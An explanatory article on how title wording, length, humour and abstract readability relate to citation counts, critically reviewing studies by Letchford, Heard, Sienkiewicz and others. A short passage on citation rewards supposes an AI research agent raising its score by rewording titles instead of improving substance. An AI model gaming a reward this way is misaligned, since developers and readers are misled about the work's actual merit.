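# Effects of writing style, readability and title framing on citations

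## How could the wording of a paper change how often it is cited?

A paper gains one citation each time a later paper lists it as a source. Universities and funders rely on citation counts when they judge research. The counts track merit only roughly, because they also vary with the number of authors, the journal, the length of the paper's own reference list and, possibly, the writing. Bibliometricians, who study the research literature statistically, have spent decades comparing citation counts with the length of titles, the difficulty of abstracts and the enthusiasm of the wording.

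Researchers study this question partly to make evaluation fairer. Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Regression for Citation Data*, argue that evaluators need to know which factors are associated with citations but have no bearing on quality, so that they can allow for them. There is no agreed list of these factors. Kousha and Thelwall (2022), in *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment*, reviewed the field for the four UK higher education funding bodies and found that longer titles were associated with more citations in some studies, fewer in others and no difference in the rest. The results on readability also conflict.

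### One trial, two write-ups

In a hypothetical trial, researchers text a random half of 4,000 patients at two clinics the day before their appointments. Of the 2,000 patients who get no text, 400 miss their appointments, compared with 300 of the 2,000 who get one.

The first write-up is titled "Effects of Short Message Service Prompting on Outpatient Non-Attendance: A Two-Centre Randomised Controlled Trial". Its abstract opens with forty words on the burden of non-attendance on health systems and gives the result only in the last line, as "a statistically significant reduction". The second write-up is titled "A text message the day before cuts missed appointments by a quarter", and its second sentence gives the two figures, 20 per cent and 15 per cent.

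The two versions have the same substance, meaning the question, method, data and results. They differ in presentation, which is everything about a paper that can change without changing those four. Adding a third clinic, or counting late arrivals as well as absences, would have changed the substance.

Wording cannot always be separated clearly from content. A sentence admitting that staff at one clinic knew which patients had received messages is only wording, in a sense, but a reader who never sees it will judge the trial differently. The definition also covers dishonest presentation. A third write-up could describe the message as "a revolutionary solution to non-attendance", and the data would still show a fall from 20 to 15 per cent.

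*The Quest for Citations* (2006), a working paper by the marketing scholar Stefan Stremersch and his co-authors, compared three explanations of why papers are cited. On the universalist view, scholars cite a paper for what it contributes. On the social constructivist view, they cite partly to persuade, and it matters who wrote the paper. The third explanation is how the paper is presented. All three can operate at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

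### From the title to the reference list

Most readers first see a paper in a list of search results, a journal's contents page or an email alert, which shows only the title and perhaps the authors' names. Some of them open the abstract, some of those read the paper, and some of those understand it, remember it when they write their own paper, and cite it. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that an interesting or informative title may attract attention, and therefore readers and citations. Many of the later steps can depend on the abstract alone. Neubauer, Bartz-Schmidt and Gelisken (2026), in *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023*, point out that it is sometimes the only part that researchers and clinicians read.

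A better title could increase citations by getting more people to open the abstract. Suppose 2,000 researchers see the title, 100 open the abstract, 20 read the paper and 4 cite it. Now suppose a better title brings 120 to the abstract. If the extra 20 are as interested as the first 100, the paper gets 4.8 citations on average, a gain of 20%. The gain would probably be smaller, because the people who most needed the result would have opened the abstract under almost any title. It could be close to zero in a small field where researchers read nearly every paper.

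*The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues, 2017) cites 1994 work by the psychologist James Hartley, who rewrote scientific abstracts to make them more readable and found that academics understood them better. Comprehension is only one step towards a citation, since a reader may understand a paper perfectly and have no reason to cite it. Fereshteh Didegah and Mike Thelwall, in a study of about 48,000 papers from 2000 to 2009, suggest that scholars may simply scan an abstract for keywords to see whether the paper is relevant, in which case the right technical terms would matter more than easy sentences.

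Citations can also lead to more citations. Didegah and Thelwall, in *Which Factors Help Authors Produce the Highest Impact Research?*, treat the first citation as a hurdle. Once a paper has been cited, search systems such as Google Scholar may list it higher, and the first citation may act as an endorsement. So a title that attracts one early reader might in principle bring the paper several later ones.

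The wording of a title and abstract may also help persuade editors and referees to accept a paper in a better-known journal, where more people will see it. Didegah and Thelwall found that a journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of recent citations to each of its articles, was the main predictor of citations in all three fields they examined. One extra unit of impact factor was associated with 31.9 per cent more citations in chemistry, 27.8 per cent more in the social sciences and 15.6 per cent more in biology and biochemistry.

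Those percentages do not measure what the same paper would gain by appearing in a more selective journal, because selective journals also choose papers for their substance. A study of wording that compares papers only within the same journal will miss any effect the wording had on getting them accepted there, but ignoring the journal will mix that effect with the effect of the better substance that selective journals attract.

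Didegah and Thelwall doubt that authors could gain citations by manipulating the factors in their study, since the factors associated with citations presumably reflect underlying properties of the research. If they are right, the second write-up of the text-message trial would be cited no more than the first, and any link between plain titles and citations would arise because authors with strong results tend to write plain titles. A correlation alone cannot show whether plain titles themselves attract citations.

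### How to read a citation figure

Citation counts are very unequal. In the data behind *Citations in Software Engineering* (2019), papers had a mean of 22.48 citations and a median of 6. A few heavily cited papers pull the mean far above what is typical, so raw averages can mislead. If a study compares a hundred papers with short titles to a hundred with long ones, a single paper with 2,000 citations adds 20 to its group's mean, whether or not title length affects citations.

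Age and field also distort the comparison, because older papers have had longer to be cited and researchers in some fields cite far more heavily than those in others. The usual remedy is a normalised citation count, which in its simplest form is the paper's citations divided by the average for papers from the same field and year. A paper with 12 citations would score 1.5 if that average were 8, but 0.5 if it were 24.

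Without this step, field can act as a confounder, affecting both wording and citations and so making them correlate. An earlier study had found that harder abstracts attracted more citations, and Didegah and Thelwall suggest that researchers in more quantitative fields may both write harder abstracts and cite more. They included publication year in their own model but did not normalise citation counts by field, and they say that citation levels vary within each of their three broad categories. Even including the year may not be enough. According to *The discretised lognormal and hooked power law distributions for complete citation data* (2016), citations do not rise with age in any simple way, so a regression may handle the year badly, and it is safer to compare papers within a single year.

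To deal with the inequality, many studies work with the logarithm of the count, which pulls in the extreme values. Thelwall and Wilson tried several methods on simulated data of the lopsided shape that citation counts tend to have. They recommend adding one to every count (zero has no logarithm), taking the log and fitting an ordinary linear regression:

ln(citations + 1) = a + b × (feature of the wording) + other terms

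A one-unit increase in the feature multiplies the left-hand count by e^b, where b is the coefficient, so the percentage change is 100 × (e^b − 1). When b is small, this is nearly the same as 100 × b, so a coefficient of 0.05 means about 5 per cent more citations. This approximation fails for large coefficients, since 0.5 means 65 per cent more citations and −0.5 means 39 per cent fewer. Strictly, the percentages apply to citations plus one, but this makes a difference only for papers with very few citations.

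The size of a reported effect also depends on the unit used. In biology and biochemistry, Didegah and Thelwall found that one extra point on a 100-point readability scale went with about 0.3 per cent fewer citations. About 60 per cent of their scores lay between 10 and 30, so a realistic change is 20 points, for which they report 6.1 per cent fewer citations. That is less than half a citation for a paper with six, and they call even this larger effect probably too small to be worth considering.

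Their model uses negative binomial regression, another common method, which works on the counts directly but has coefficients that convert to percentages in the same way. According to *The discretised lognormal and hooked power law distributions for complete citation data*, earlier simulations showed that negative binomial regression finds nonexistent relationships more often than its stated error rate allows. A small effect that only just passes the test in such a model is therefore less trustworthy than it appears.

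### What a readability score measures

Anyone can count the words in a title. Difficulty is harder to pin down, and most studies use a readability score, a number that a formula computes from surface features of the text. The most popular is Flesch Reading Ease, which Plavén-Sigray and colleagues give as:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A score of 100 should suit a reader of ten or eleven, and scores between 0 and 30 suit college graduates. Research papers score near the bottom of the scale, and 22 per cent of the biomedical and general science abstracts from 2015 that Plavén-Sigray and colleagues analysed scored below zero.

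A text with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 29, because the sentence term subtracts 25.4 and the word term subtracts 152.3. *Readability of the 100 Most-Cited Neuroimaging Papers Assessed by Common Readability Formulae* reports a similar average for articles in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. If every sentence is split in half, the sentence term subtracts 12.7 and the score rises to about 42, even though the words are no easier. The text may well be harder to follow if the splits removed words like "because" and "although" that connected the steps of the argument.

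Two other common formulas give a US school grade, so a higher number means harder text. The Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59, and the same cut lowers the example from grade 15.4 to grade 10.5. The web page *Readability Formulas* gives the Gunning Fog index as 0.4 × (average sentence length + percentage of words with three or more syllables), and on this index the cut lowers the example by five grades.

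Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues recognized this weakness in 1975, when they presented the Flesch-Kincaid grade in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*. They based it on tests of 531 US Navy personnel, who filled in every fifth word in 18 passages from training manuals. They kept sentence length in the formula because it improved the predictions, but noted that a writer can fairly easily just cut sentences in two. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues likewise warn that changing a text only to raise its score does not automatically make it more understandable. A text also gets the same score whoever reads it, so the six syllables of "electrophoresis" count as difficulty even for a biochemist who reads the word easily.

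Because the score combines sentence length and word length, it can hide what happened to each. Neubauer and colleagues scored 198,201 ophthalmology abstracts from January 2000 to September 2025 and found a break in October 2023. The median score fell from 30.7 in the two years before it to 28.4 in the two years after. Sentences kept getting shorter throughout, which should have raised the score, but words grew longer fast enough to outweigh that. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, though the researchers say their data cannot establish the cause. The drop is about a fifth of what the example gained from some extra full stops. When a study links "readability" to citations, the link could come from either sentence length or word length.

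### Citations as a reward

The question also matters when an AI system writes the papers. A research agent is an AI system that carries out studies and writes them up. It is usually built on a language model, which has learned to predict and produce text. Developers can train such an agent by scoring its work and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. With a citation reward, papers that receive more citations score higher. Real citations take years to arrive, so developers may prefer to use a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict citations from the text and can do so immediately. Researchers have already trained AI systems on citation data.

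Both kinds of score mix substance with presentation. An agent in charge of the text-message trial might raise its reward by recruiting a third clinic or by changing the title, which takes almost no effort. How much a new title would raise the reward depends on how much wording affects real citations or, with a reward model, the model's prediction. These two effects may differ in size.

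## Do short, funny or declarative titles bring more citations?

*The advantage of short paper titles*, a brief report by Letchford, Moat and Preis (2015), claimed that papers with shorter titles get more citations. The science press covered it that August.

The three researchers at Warwick Business School used the citation database Scopus to find the 20,000 most cited articles from each year from 2007 to 2013, 140,000 in all. They counted the characters in every title, including spaces and punctuation. Within each year, they used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking by title length matched the ranking by citations. Tau is the share of all possible pairs in which the paper with the longer title has more citations, minus the share in which it has fewer. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship.

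For 2010, tau was −0.07, which means that, ignoring ties, the paper with the shorter title had more citations in 53.5 per cent of pairs. Tau was also negative in the other six years. The link is statistically solid, but title length predicts which of two papers has more citations only slightly better than chance.

Much of this small link came from differences between journals. When Letchford and colleagues adjusted the rankings for the journal, tau for 2010 shrank to −0.020, meaning that the paper with the shorter title was cited more in 51 of every 100 pairs. After this adjustment, they found a link for 2007 to 2010 but none for 2011 to 2013. The link was stronger when they compared whole journals, with a tau of −0.19 between median title length and median citations across 361 journals in 2010.

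Papers with short titles may be cited more partly because prestigious journals limit title length. *Nature* allows two printed lines, about 75 to 90 characters, according to the medical news site ecancer. Letchford and colleagues also suggest that incremental research may appear under longer titles in less prestigious journals, or that short titles may be easier to understand. Shortening a title would help an author only if this last explanation is right.

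### The claim that each character costs 1.8 per cent

The publicity made the effect sound much larger. In its press release *Short paper titles have an advantage*, Warwick Business School said each extra character reduced a paper's citations in 2011 by about 1.8 per cent, and the news agency AFP quoted Letchford giving 1.78 per cent in *Size matters for science paper writers, study finds* (2015).

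The number matches the result of a regression in the original report that predicts the base-10 logarithm of citations from title length, allowing for the journal. The coefficient for 2011 is −0.0078 per character, so each extra character multiplies predicted citations by 10^−0.0078, or 0.982, a drop of 1.8 per cent. The drops compound, so adding 30 characters, about the length of ": a two-centre randomised trial", would multiply citations by 0.982^30, or 0.58. Those words alone seem very unlikely to reduce a paper's citations by 42 per cent.

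The same report gives other reasons for doubt. The press figure is for 2011, one of the years in which the adjusted rankings showed no detectable link between title length and citations. The Royal Society, which publishes the journal, mentioned this in its summary, *The advantage of shorter titles* (2015), on the day the report came out. The regression coefficients also shrink from −0.0118 for 2007 to −0.0005 for 2013, although the 2013 papers had had less than two years to collect citations.

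The coefficients also probably do not measure the effect of a single character, although the report defines them that way. A companion regression compares whole journals, and its coefficient for 2010 is −0.0174 per character. At that rate, a journal with a median title length of 60 characters would get about 25 times the citations of one with a median of 140. But in the researchers' plot of these journals, median citations range only from about 60 to 220, less than a fourfold difference.

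*On the relationships between bibliographic characteristics of scientific documents* (Zahedi and Haustein, 2017) analysed about 1.2 million articles and reviews from 2012. Thirty extra characters in the title went with roughly 3 per cent more citations in biomedicine and 6 per cent more in the natural sciences and engineering, and with almost no difference in the life and earth sciences. The analysis controlled for the numbers of references and pages, among other things, but not for the journal. It also controlled for the number of authors, except in the natural sciences and engineering.

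Letchford gave AFP an example using two papers published in *Science* in 2010. "A draft sequence of the neandertal genome", a title of about 40 characters, had 700 citations, while a paper on energy transfer in nanocrystals, with a title of about 100 characters, had 68. It is hard to isolate the effect of title length from this example, because a first draft of the Neanderthal genome would have drawn hundreds of citations under almost any title.

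### Why a larger sample points the other way

Sienkiewicz and Altmann (2016), in *Impact of lexical and sentiment factors on the popularity of scientific papers*, studied about 4.3 million articles, not just highly cited ones, from more than 1,500 journals. The articles appeared from 1995 to 2004, and the study counted their citations up to the end of 2014. It analysed each journal separately and measured title length relative to the other titles in that journal, so differences between journals could not produce the result.

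They used quantile regression. Ordinary regression fits a line through the average, while quantile regression fits one at a chosen level, such as with half the papers below it or with 98 per cent below it. It can therefore detect a feature that goes with more citations for typical papers but fewer for the most cited ones.

The link between title length and citations varied across the citation range. At the bottom (the line with 2 per cent of papers below it), longer titles went with more citations in 71 per cent of journals. That share fell to 56 per cent at the median and 28 per cent at the top. The coefficient for title length was clearly lower at the top than at the median in 44 per cent of journals, and clearly higher in fewer than 3 per cent. *Science* follows this pattern, although an ordinary regression on its papers finds no clear link.

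Sienkiewicz and Altmann conclude that papers with short titles more often get very many or very few citations. If so, a study of only highly cited papers can get the direction of the relationship wrong. Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers with short titles and 100 with long ones. Of the short-titled papers, 60 get 2 citations, 30 get 10 and 10 get 100. Of the long-titled papers, 90 get 15 citations and 10 get 60. The long-titled papers have a higher mean (19.5 citations to 14.2) and a higher median (15 to 2). But a researcher who kept only papers with at least 50 citations would compare ten short-titled papers with 100 each to ten long-titled papers with 60 each, and would conclude that short titles bring more citations.

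Combining papers from different journals can also reverse the relationship between title length and citations. Suppose that in a selective journal, papers with 60-character titles average 50 citations and those with 80-character titles average 55. In a less selective journal, papers with 110-character titles average 10 citations and those with 130-character titles average 12. Longer titles do slightly better in both journals. In the combined data, however, the papers with shorter titles average about five times as many citations because they appeared in the selective journal.

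Letchford and colleagues' sample was open to both problems, since it held only the top 1.1 to 1.5 per cent of each year's papers. They adjusted the rankings to account for journals, but no such adjustment can make up for the lack of typical papers in the sample.

The larger study does not establish that authors should write longer titles, either. At the median, the link between longer titles and more citations held in only 56 per cent of journals, and its size varied widely. A title one standard deviation longer than average went with almost 40 per cent more citations in the *Lancet* but less than 4 per cent more in *Nature*. Sienkiewicz and Altmann also examined each feature without holding the others constant. Papers with more authors tend to have both longer titles and more citations, so some of the apparent benefit of length may come from having more authors.

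Hudson (2016), *An analysis of the titles of papers submitted to the UK REF*, covers some 155,000 journal papers from the 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of research in UK universities. Papers with more authors tended to have longer titles in 34 of 36 disciplines. Twelve of the disciplines had enough citation data for regressions, and in eleven of those, longer titles were associated with significantly fewer citations when the number of authors was held constant. In clinical medicine, where papers averaged 41 citations, doubling the length of the title was associated with about 19 fewer citations.

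Hudson's apparent support for short titles could come from selection and journal prestige, even if length had no effect. Each academic could submit only four pieces of work and would naturally choose their best, so the sample leans towards successful papers. Hudson's regressions also did not control for the journal.

Other studies have found no link between title length and citations. *Analyzing Linguistic Complexity and Scientific Impact* (Lu, Bu and colleagues, 2019) cites one such study, by Didegah and Thelwall, which covered biology, chemistry and the social sciences. The best guess is that length alone matters little for a typical paper.

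### Colons, questions and stated results

In *If this title is funny, will you cite me?*, Heard, Cull and White (2023) compared several forms of title in ecology and evolution. They started with all 2,439 papers that nine well-known journals published in 2000 and 2001. They counted citations for 1,064 of these, made up of 414 whose titles at least one reader had marked as humorous or as containing a cultural reference, and 650 chosen at random from the rest.

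Heard and colleagues also counted self-citations, meaning citations from later papers that share at least one author with the original. They treat self-citations as a sign of a paper's importance, independent of its title, because authors already know about their own papers. The percentages below come from the coefficients of their best-fitting models, which hold the other listed features and the type of article constant. A dash means the best model for self-citations left the feature out.

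| Title contains | All citations | Self-citations |
|---|---|---|
| A colon or dash dividing it in two | +52% | +13% |
| A question | +4% | −7% |
| A statement of the main result | +18% | – |
| The name of a country or region | +9% | +28% |
| The scientific name of a species or genus | −32% | – |
| An acronym | −41% | – |

Heard and colleagues report tiny P values for nearly all the figures in the middle column, but these overstate the certainty. The study used Poisson regression, which assumes that counts scatter only slightly around their predicted values. Under that assumption, a paper predicted to get 100 citations would nearly always get between about 80 and 120. The actual counts ranged from zero to more than 2,300, and the model predicted them poorly. A rough correction based on the model's reported fit makes the standard errors about ten times larger. The figures for colons and species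 names would still be very unlikely to be due to chance, but the others could be.

The acronym result is especially fragile. Its standard error implies that the papers with acronyms in their titles had only about 370 citations in total, so the 41 per cent drop probably comes from fewer than ten papers. That is too few to support the researchers' suggestion that the drop adds to the case against acronyms.

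Titles with colons do less well outside ecology. Across all of Hudson's data, a colon was associated with extra citations equal to about 11 per cent of the discipline's average, and the gain was significant in five of the twelve disciplines. Hudson also describes earlier studies that conflict. Jamali and Nikzad found fewer citations for titles with colons in six journals from the open-access publisher PLoS. Van Wesel and colleagues found more in applied physics, fewer in general medicine and no difference in sociology. The differences between fields probably arise because researchers in each field use two-part titles for different kinds of paper, rather than because readers react differently to colons.

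In ecology, papers with question titles were cited about as often as other papers, but in Hudson's data they fell short by about 17 per cent of the disciplinary average, or about 16 citations in clinical medicine. Readers may dislike having to open a paper to learn the answer. Hudson also cites Ball's suggestion that a question mark helps authors publish quickly when they are not fully confident of their results. If authors use question titles for their less certain findings, those papers would attract fewer citations under any title.

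Among the 5,158 computer science papers in Hudson's data, a title's length and its use of colons or questions had no significant link with citations. Papers with colons in their titles had about 2 more citations, compared with an average of 11, but the margin of error included zero.

The evidence that declarative titles bring more citations is weaker than the advice to write them suggests. A title that states the main result, such as "A text message the day before cuts missed appointments by a quarter", could help because readers can learn the finding from the search results and cite it without opening the paper. But the 18 per cent advantage in ecology disappeared when Heard and colleagues excluded reviews and commentaries and looked only at primary research. Paiva, Lima and Paiva (2012) reported in their title that "Articles with short titles describing the results are cited more often".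 However, an author can only write such a title if the result fits in one sentence, which is not the case for a trial with mixed outcomes across six subgroups. Comparing the citations of papers with and without these titles would therefore measure the clarity of the results as well as the wording of the titles.

### Funny titles

Humour is harder to measure than the use of colons. Heard and colleagues asked ten readers, who saw no author or journal names, to rate each of the 2,439 titles from 0 (completely serious) to 6 (extremely funny). Few titles received any rating above 0, and the readers agreed only weakly about which ones were funny. "Nice Snake, Shame About the Legs" scored highest, and of the top-rated titles that the researchers list, it was the only one that all ten readers rated above 0.

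Heard and colleagues found that funnier titles went with more citations once they corrected for a paper's importance. Before the correction, papers with the funniest titles had about 20 per cent fewer citations than papers with entirely serious ones. They also had 82 per cent fewer self-citations, which Heard and colleagues take to mean that authors reserve funny titles for papers they consider less important. To correct for this, they divided each paper's total citations by its self-citations. The ratio rose by 23 per cent for each extra point of humour and roughly doubled from the most serious titles to the funniest.

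Earlier studies did not make this correction. As Heard and colleagues summarise them, Sagi and Yechiam found slightly fewer citations for the funniest titles in psychology journals, while Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference in ecology and entomology. Subotic and Mukherjee, also in psychology, found that papers with funny titles were downloaded more but not cited more. This may be because jokes get people to open papers they have no reason to use.

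The idea that authors choose titles partly according to the importance of the work is convincing, and it probably applies to more than jokes. Dividing total citations by self-citations to correct for importance is less convincing. This works only if both rise in proportion as papers become more important, and Heard and colleagues' own figures suggest that they can rise at quite different rates. Review articles had about three times as many citations as primary research papers, but only about 1.2 times as many self-citations. The correction would therefore make reviews look heavily over-cited for their importance, but the reason is that they are useful to many people other than their authors, not that they have better titles.

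Something similar may happen with funny titles. An author who writes a light-hearted essay on whether to abandon the ecosystem concept may never return to the subject, and so have little reason to cite the essay, while dozens of other ecologists cite it to argue with it. The essay would then have a high ratio of total citations to self-citations even if its title weren't funny.

The size of the corrected effect also depends on the method. In the models that held other title features constant, each point of humour went with about 9 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer self-citations. These figures imply a corrected gain of about 6 per cent per point, about a quarter of the 23 per cent that the researchers report. A joke seems to do less harm than the raw numbers suggest, but it is still unclear whether it helps.

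### Broad titles and broad studies

The most consistent finding about titles is that papers get fewer citations when the title names a species. Heard and colleagues found 32 per cent fewer citations for papers with a scientific name in the title, and they list three earlier studies with results in the same direction. Lu and colleagues report that in one of them, Fox and Burns (2015) found that papers with more general titles received more citations than papers whose titles named a particular organism.

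Heard and colleagues say that authors may wish to consider deleting the Latin name from a title, which an ecologist could easily do. They argue that if papers with species names in their titles were really less important, their own authors would cite them less too. Self-citations did not fall, so the researchers suspect that readers often wrongly assume such papers are narrow.

But an important paper can still be narrow in scope. A biologist who has spent twenty years on one species of grasshopper will keep citing her earlier papers on it, while researchers who work on other insects have much less use for them. If the papers were narrow, one would expect steady self-citations and fewer citations from everyone else, so the self-citation figures cannot rule out narrow scope, which is the simplest explanation.

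In the ecology data, titles that named a country or region had 9 per cent more citations, but 28 per cent more self-citations. Heard and colleagues attribute the small advantage to importance, because they think authors tend to name places in their more important papers. Applying their correction for humour to place names would turn the 9 per cent gain into a loss of about 15 per cent. Earlier studies of place names also disagree, with some finding more citations and others fewer.

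The text-message trial from the previous section illustrates the difference between framing and scope. Its plain title does not say where the trial took place. Adding "in two Norwegian clinics" would narrow the title without changing the study, whereas running the trial in forty clinics across six countries would broaden the study itself. Comparisons of existing papers with and without place names measure both differences at once, because titles of local studies tend to name the place, while international studies usually have no single place to name. Isolating the effect of the words would require comparing studies of equal scope with different titles, or assigning titles at random.

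Even if the wording accounted for some of the benefit of a broad title, an author might gain little by removing the place name. Some of the extra readers would open the abstract hoping for a general result, find that the trial covered two clinics in one country, and leave without citing it.

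## Are papers with more readable abstracts cited more?

Researchers who compared the difficulty of abstracts with citation counts got conflicting results, with easier abstracts linked to more citations in some studies and fewer in others. Most writing guides, though, recommend short abstracts with short sentences and everyday vocabulary.

Several studies found that papers with easier text were cited more. Dowling, Hammami and Zreik found this for the journal *Economics Letters*, according to Kousha and Thelwall's 2022 review. *Writing to advance knowledge* reports a similar result for whole articles on operations and supply chains. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, found the same for papers at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. Letchford, Preis and Moat, who wrote the report on short titles,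 studied highly cited papers again in 2016 and found that those with shorter abstracts had more citations.

A longer list of studies links harder text to more citations. In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) summarise several, including Gazni's study of papers from five leading universities, Hu, Wang and Deng's comparison of highly cited and uncited papers, and Wang, Liu and Zhou's study of linguistics journals. Lennart Ante studied abstracts on emerging technologies such as virtual reality. According to Times Higher Education's *Need a citation?* (2022), he found that articles with more complex abstracts "have a lower likelihood of remaining uncited". Kousha and Thelwall's 2022 review mistakenly reports the opposite result for Ante's study.

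Other researchers found little or no link between readability and citations, among them Stremersch and his co-authors in marketing, Didegah and Thelwall in two of their three fields, and Lu and colleagues in biology and psychology. In *Do Linguistic Style and Readability of Scientific Abstracts Affect their Virality?*, Guerini, Pepe and Lepri (2012) found no difference in physics and astronomy.

| Study | Field and years | Papers | Measure | Link with citations |
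|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowling and colleagues | Economics, 2003–2012 | 3,229 | Flesch Reading Ease of abstract | Easier text, more citations |
| *Writing to advance knowledge* | Operations and supply chains, 1998–2018 | 1,476 | Readability of full text | Easier text, more citations |
| Rangarajan and Krishnan | Machine learning, 1987–2024 | 4,929 (top and bottom tenths) | 15 measures of abstract | Top tenth easier by 2.1 Flesch points |
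| Letchford and colleagues (2016) | All fields, highly cited papers, 1999–2008 | 300,000 | Length of abstract | Shorter abstracts, more citations |
| Gazni | Five universities, 2000–2009 | 264,156 | Flesch Reading Ease of abstract | Harder text, more citations (correlations of 0.47 to 0.82) |
| Hu and colleagues | 22 subject areas, 2008–2017 | 10,000 highly cited, 10,000 uncited | Text-analysis software, abstract | Highly cited papers harder |
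| Ante | 12 emerging technologies, up to 2020 | 135,502 | Three formulas, abstract | Harder text, more citations (correlations of 0.1 at most) |
| Wang and colleagues | Linguistics, 1991–2020 | 71,628 | Readability of abstract | Harder text, more citations (weak) |
| Sienkiewicz and Altmann | Over 1,500 journals, 1995–2004 | 4.3 million | Gunning Fog index of abstract | Harder text, more citations in 68% of journals |
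| Stremersch and colleagues | Marketing, 1990–2002 | 1,825 | Flesch Reading Ease of full text | Harder text, more citations (correlation of 0.02) |
| Didegah and Thelwall | Biology, chemistry, social sciences, 2000–2009 | 48,368 | Flesch Reading Ease of abstract | Harder text, more citations in biology (0.07), no link elsewhere |
| Lu and colleagues | Biology and psychology, 2003–2015 | 38,197 | 12 features of full text | No difference of practical size |
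| Guerini and colleagues | Physics and astronomy, about 2002–2012 | About 6,000 | Flesch and Fog scores of abstract | No significant difference |
| Kousha and Thelwall (2026) | UK articles assessed in the 2021 REF | 99,277 | Flesch-Kincaid grade of abstract | Weak, usually towards easier text in several biomedical and technical subjects |

Most of the effect sizes in the last column are tiny. The upper limit of 0.1 for Ante's correlations comes from *Can ChatGPT be used to predict citation counts* (de Winter, 2024). At a correlation of 0.1, the paper with the harder abstract would have more citations in about 53 of 100 random pairs of papers. For typical papers in Sienkiewicz and Altmann's data, harder abstracts went with more citations in about two thirds of journals and with fewer in the rest.

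Gazni's correlations are far too large to describe individual papers, given what the other studies found. De Winter notes that correlations above 0.5 are rare in this literature and may arise when researchers average their data before correlating it. Suppose someone calculates the average difficulty and average citations of papers in each of twenty fields. Averaging largely cancels out the differences between individual papers, so the correlation across the twenty fields could be 0.8 even if readability made no difference within any of them.

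Researchers have proposed reasons why harder writing might attract citations. Ante suggests that authors could use complex abstracts to signal competence, which would give scientists a reason to make their writing artificially difficult. Didegah and Thelwall suggest that readers may be impressed by difficult abstracts from the world's top universities but see the same prose from elsewhere as a sign of incompetence. Either explanation could be true of some readers, but the correlations are 0.1 or less, which leaves very little to explain.

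### The NeurIPS comparison

Rangarajan and Krishnan's analysis is the most recent evidence that papers with easier abstracts are cited more, but it is weaker than it sounds. They ranked NeurIPS papers by citations within each year and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth. The top tenth's abstracts scored as easier on 12 of 15 measures. They averaged 21.99 words per sentence, against 23.22 for the bottom tenth, and scored 20.8 on Flesch Reading Ease, against 18.7. The typical abstract in both groups was therefore very hard to read.

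The standard deviation of sentence length across papers was about 4.8 words, judging by the margins of error that Rangarajan and Krishnan report. The difference of 1.24 words is therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation. If you drew one paper at random from each group, the highly cited one would have the shorter sentences about 57% of the time.

Even this overstates the link for ordinary papers, because the comparison leaves out the middle 80 per cent. If two variables follow a bell curve and have a straight-line relationship, the gap between the top and bottom tenths, in standard deviations, is about 3.5 times the correlation. A gap of a quarter of a standard deviation for sentence length therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, and the gap for the Flesch score corresponds to about 0.05. Didegah and Thelwall found a correlation of about 0.07 in biology, but in the opposite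 direction. These results appear in the literature as evidence for and against plain writing, though all are close to zero.

Agreement on 12 of the 15 measures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the formulas include sentence length, so shorter sentences improve many of the scores at once. The three exceptions (Dale-Chall, Coleman-Liau and FORCAST) depend heavily on vocabulary. Rangarajan and Krishnan suggest that these formulas are less sensitive to the relevant differences in style, but on all three, the highly cited papers scored as harder to read by more than the margins of error. The simplest interpretation is that the highly cited papers had slightly shorter sentences and, by these measures, slightly harder words.

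Papers with shorter sentences may also have other advantages. A large laboratory may have more colleagues to edit a draft, and its papers may be cited more because its researchers are better known or have more computing power. The comparison accounts for publication year but not for authors or topic. The pattern isn't confined to machine learning. Hohmann and Connell found in 2025 that highly cited conservation biology papers also had shorter sentences than rarely cited ones, though the same objection would apply there.

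### Why the results disagree

The link is so weak that modest differences in method can change its direction. One problem is that readability formulas can score difficult text as easy. The sentence "A smooth map is flat, and a flat map need not be smooth" has thirteen one-syllable words and scores 109 on Flesch Reading Ease, easier than the level for a ten-year-old. But it is a statement in algebraic geometry that most people with a mathematics degree could not explain. The formulas can also score text as difficult because it contains long words that experts read easily, such as "electrophoresis".

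Readability formulas also ignore layout and the order of the information. Structured abstracts, with headings such as "Methods" and "Results", can be easier to use, but the headings barely change a Flesch score. Kousha and Thelwall's 2022 review includes two small studies of whether structured abstracts are cited more. One covered 545 psychiatry papers and found a correlation of 0.03 between structured abstracts and citations. The other covered 757 clinical papers and found fewer citations for structured abstracts.

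Comparing papers across fields is another problem, because fields with harder-to-read abstracts may also get more citations. Ante's sample covered twelve technologies and Hu and colleagues' covered 22 subject areas, so both mix different writing and citation habits.

Kousha and Thelwall (2026) dealt with differences between fields better than most, by analysing 34 subject areas separately and using normalised citation counts. In several biomedical and technical subjects, they found weak correlations, usually with easier text being cited more. This would be expected if differences between fields had produced some of the earlier results. However, UK departments had chosen these articles as their best work, and leaving out weaker papers can shrink a correlation.

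Differences between fields can't be the whole explanation, since Sienkiewicz and Altmann compared papers within the same journal and still found that those with harder abstracts were cited more in most journals. But a single journal can mix topics. In an ecology journal, a genetics paper may have more long words and a larger potential audience than a paper on the nesting habits of one bird species.

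Publication year can make readable abstracts appear to attract more citations than they do. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues analysed 709,577 abstracts from 1881 to 2015 and found that they had become harder to read over time. At NeurIPS, the average Flesch score fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024. Older papers therefore tend to have easier abstracts, and they have had longer to collect citations. This would bias a comparison of raw citation counts across decades, but Rangarajan and Krishnan avoided the problem by ranking papers within each year.

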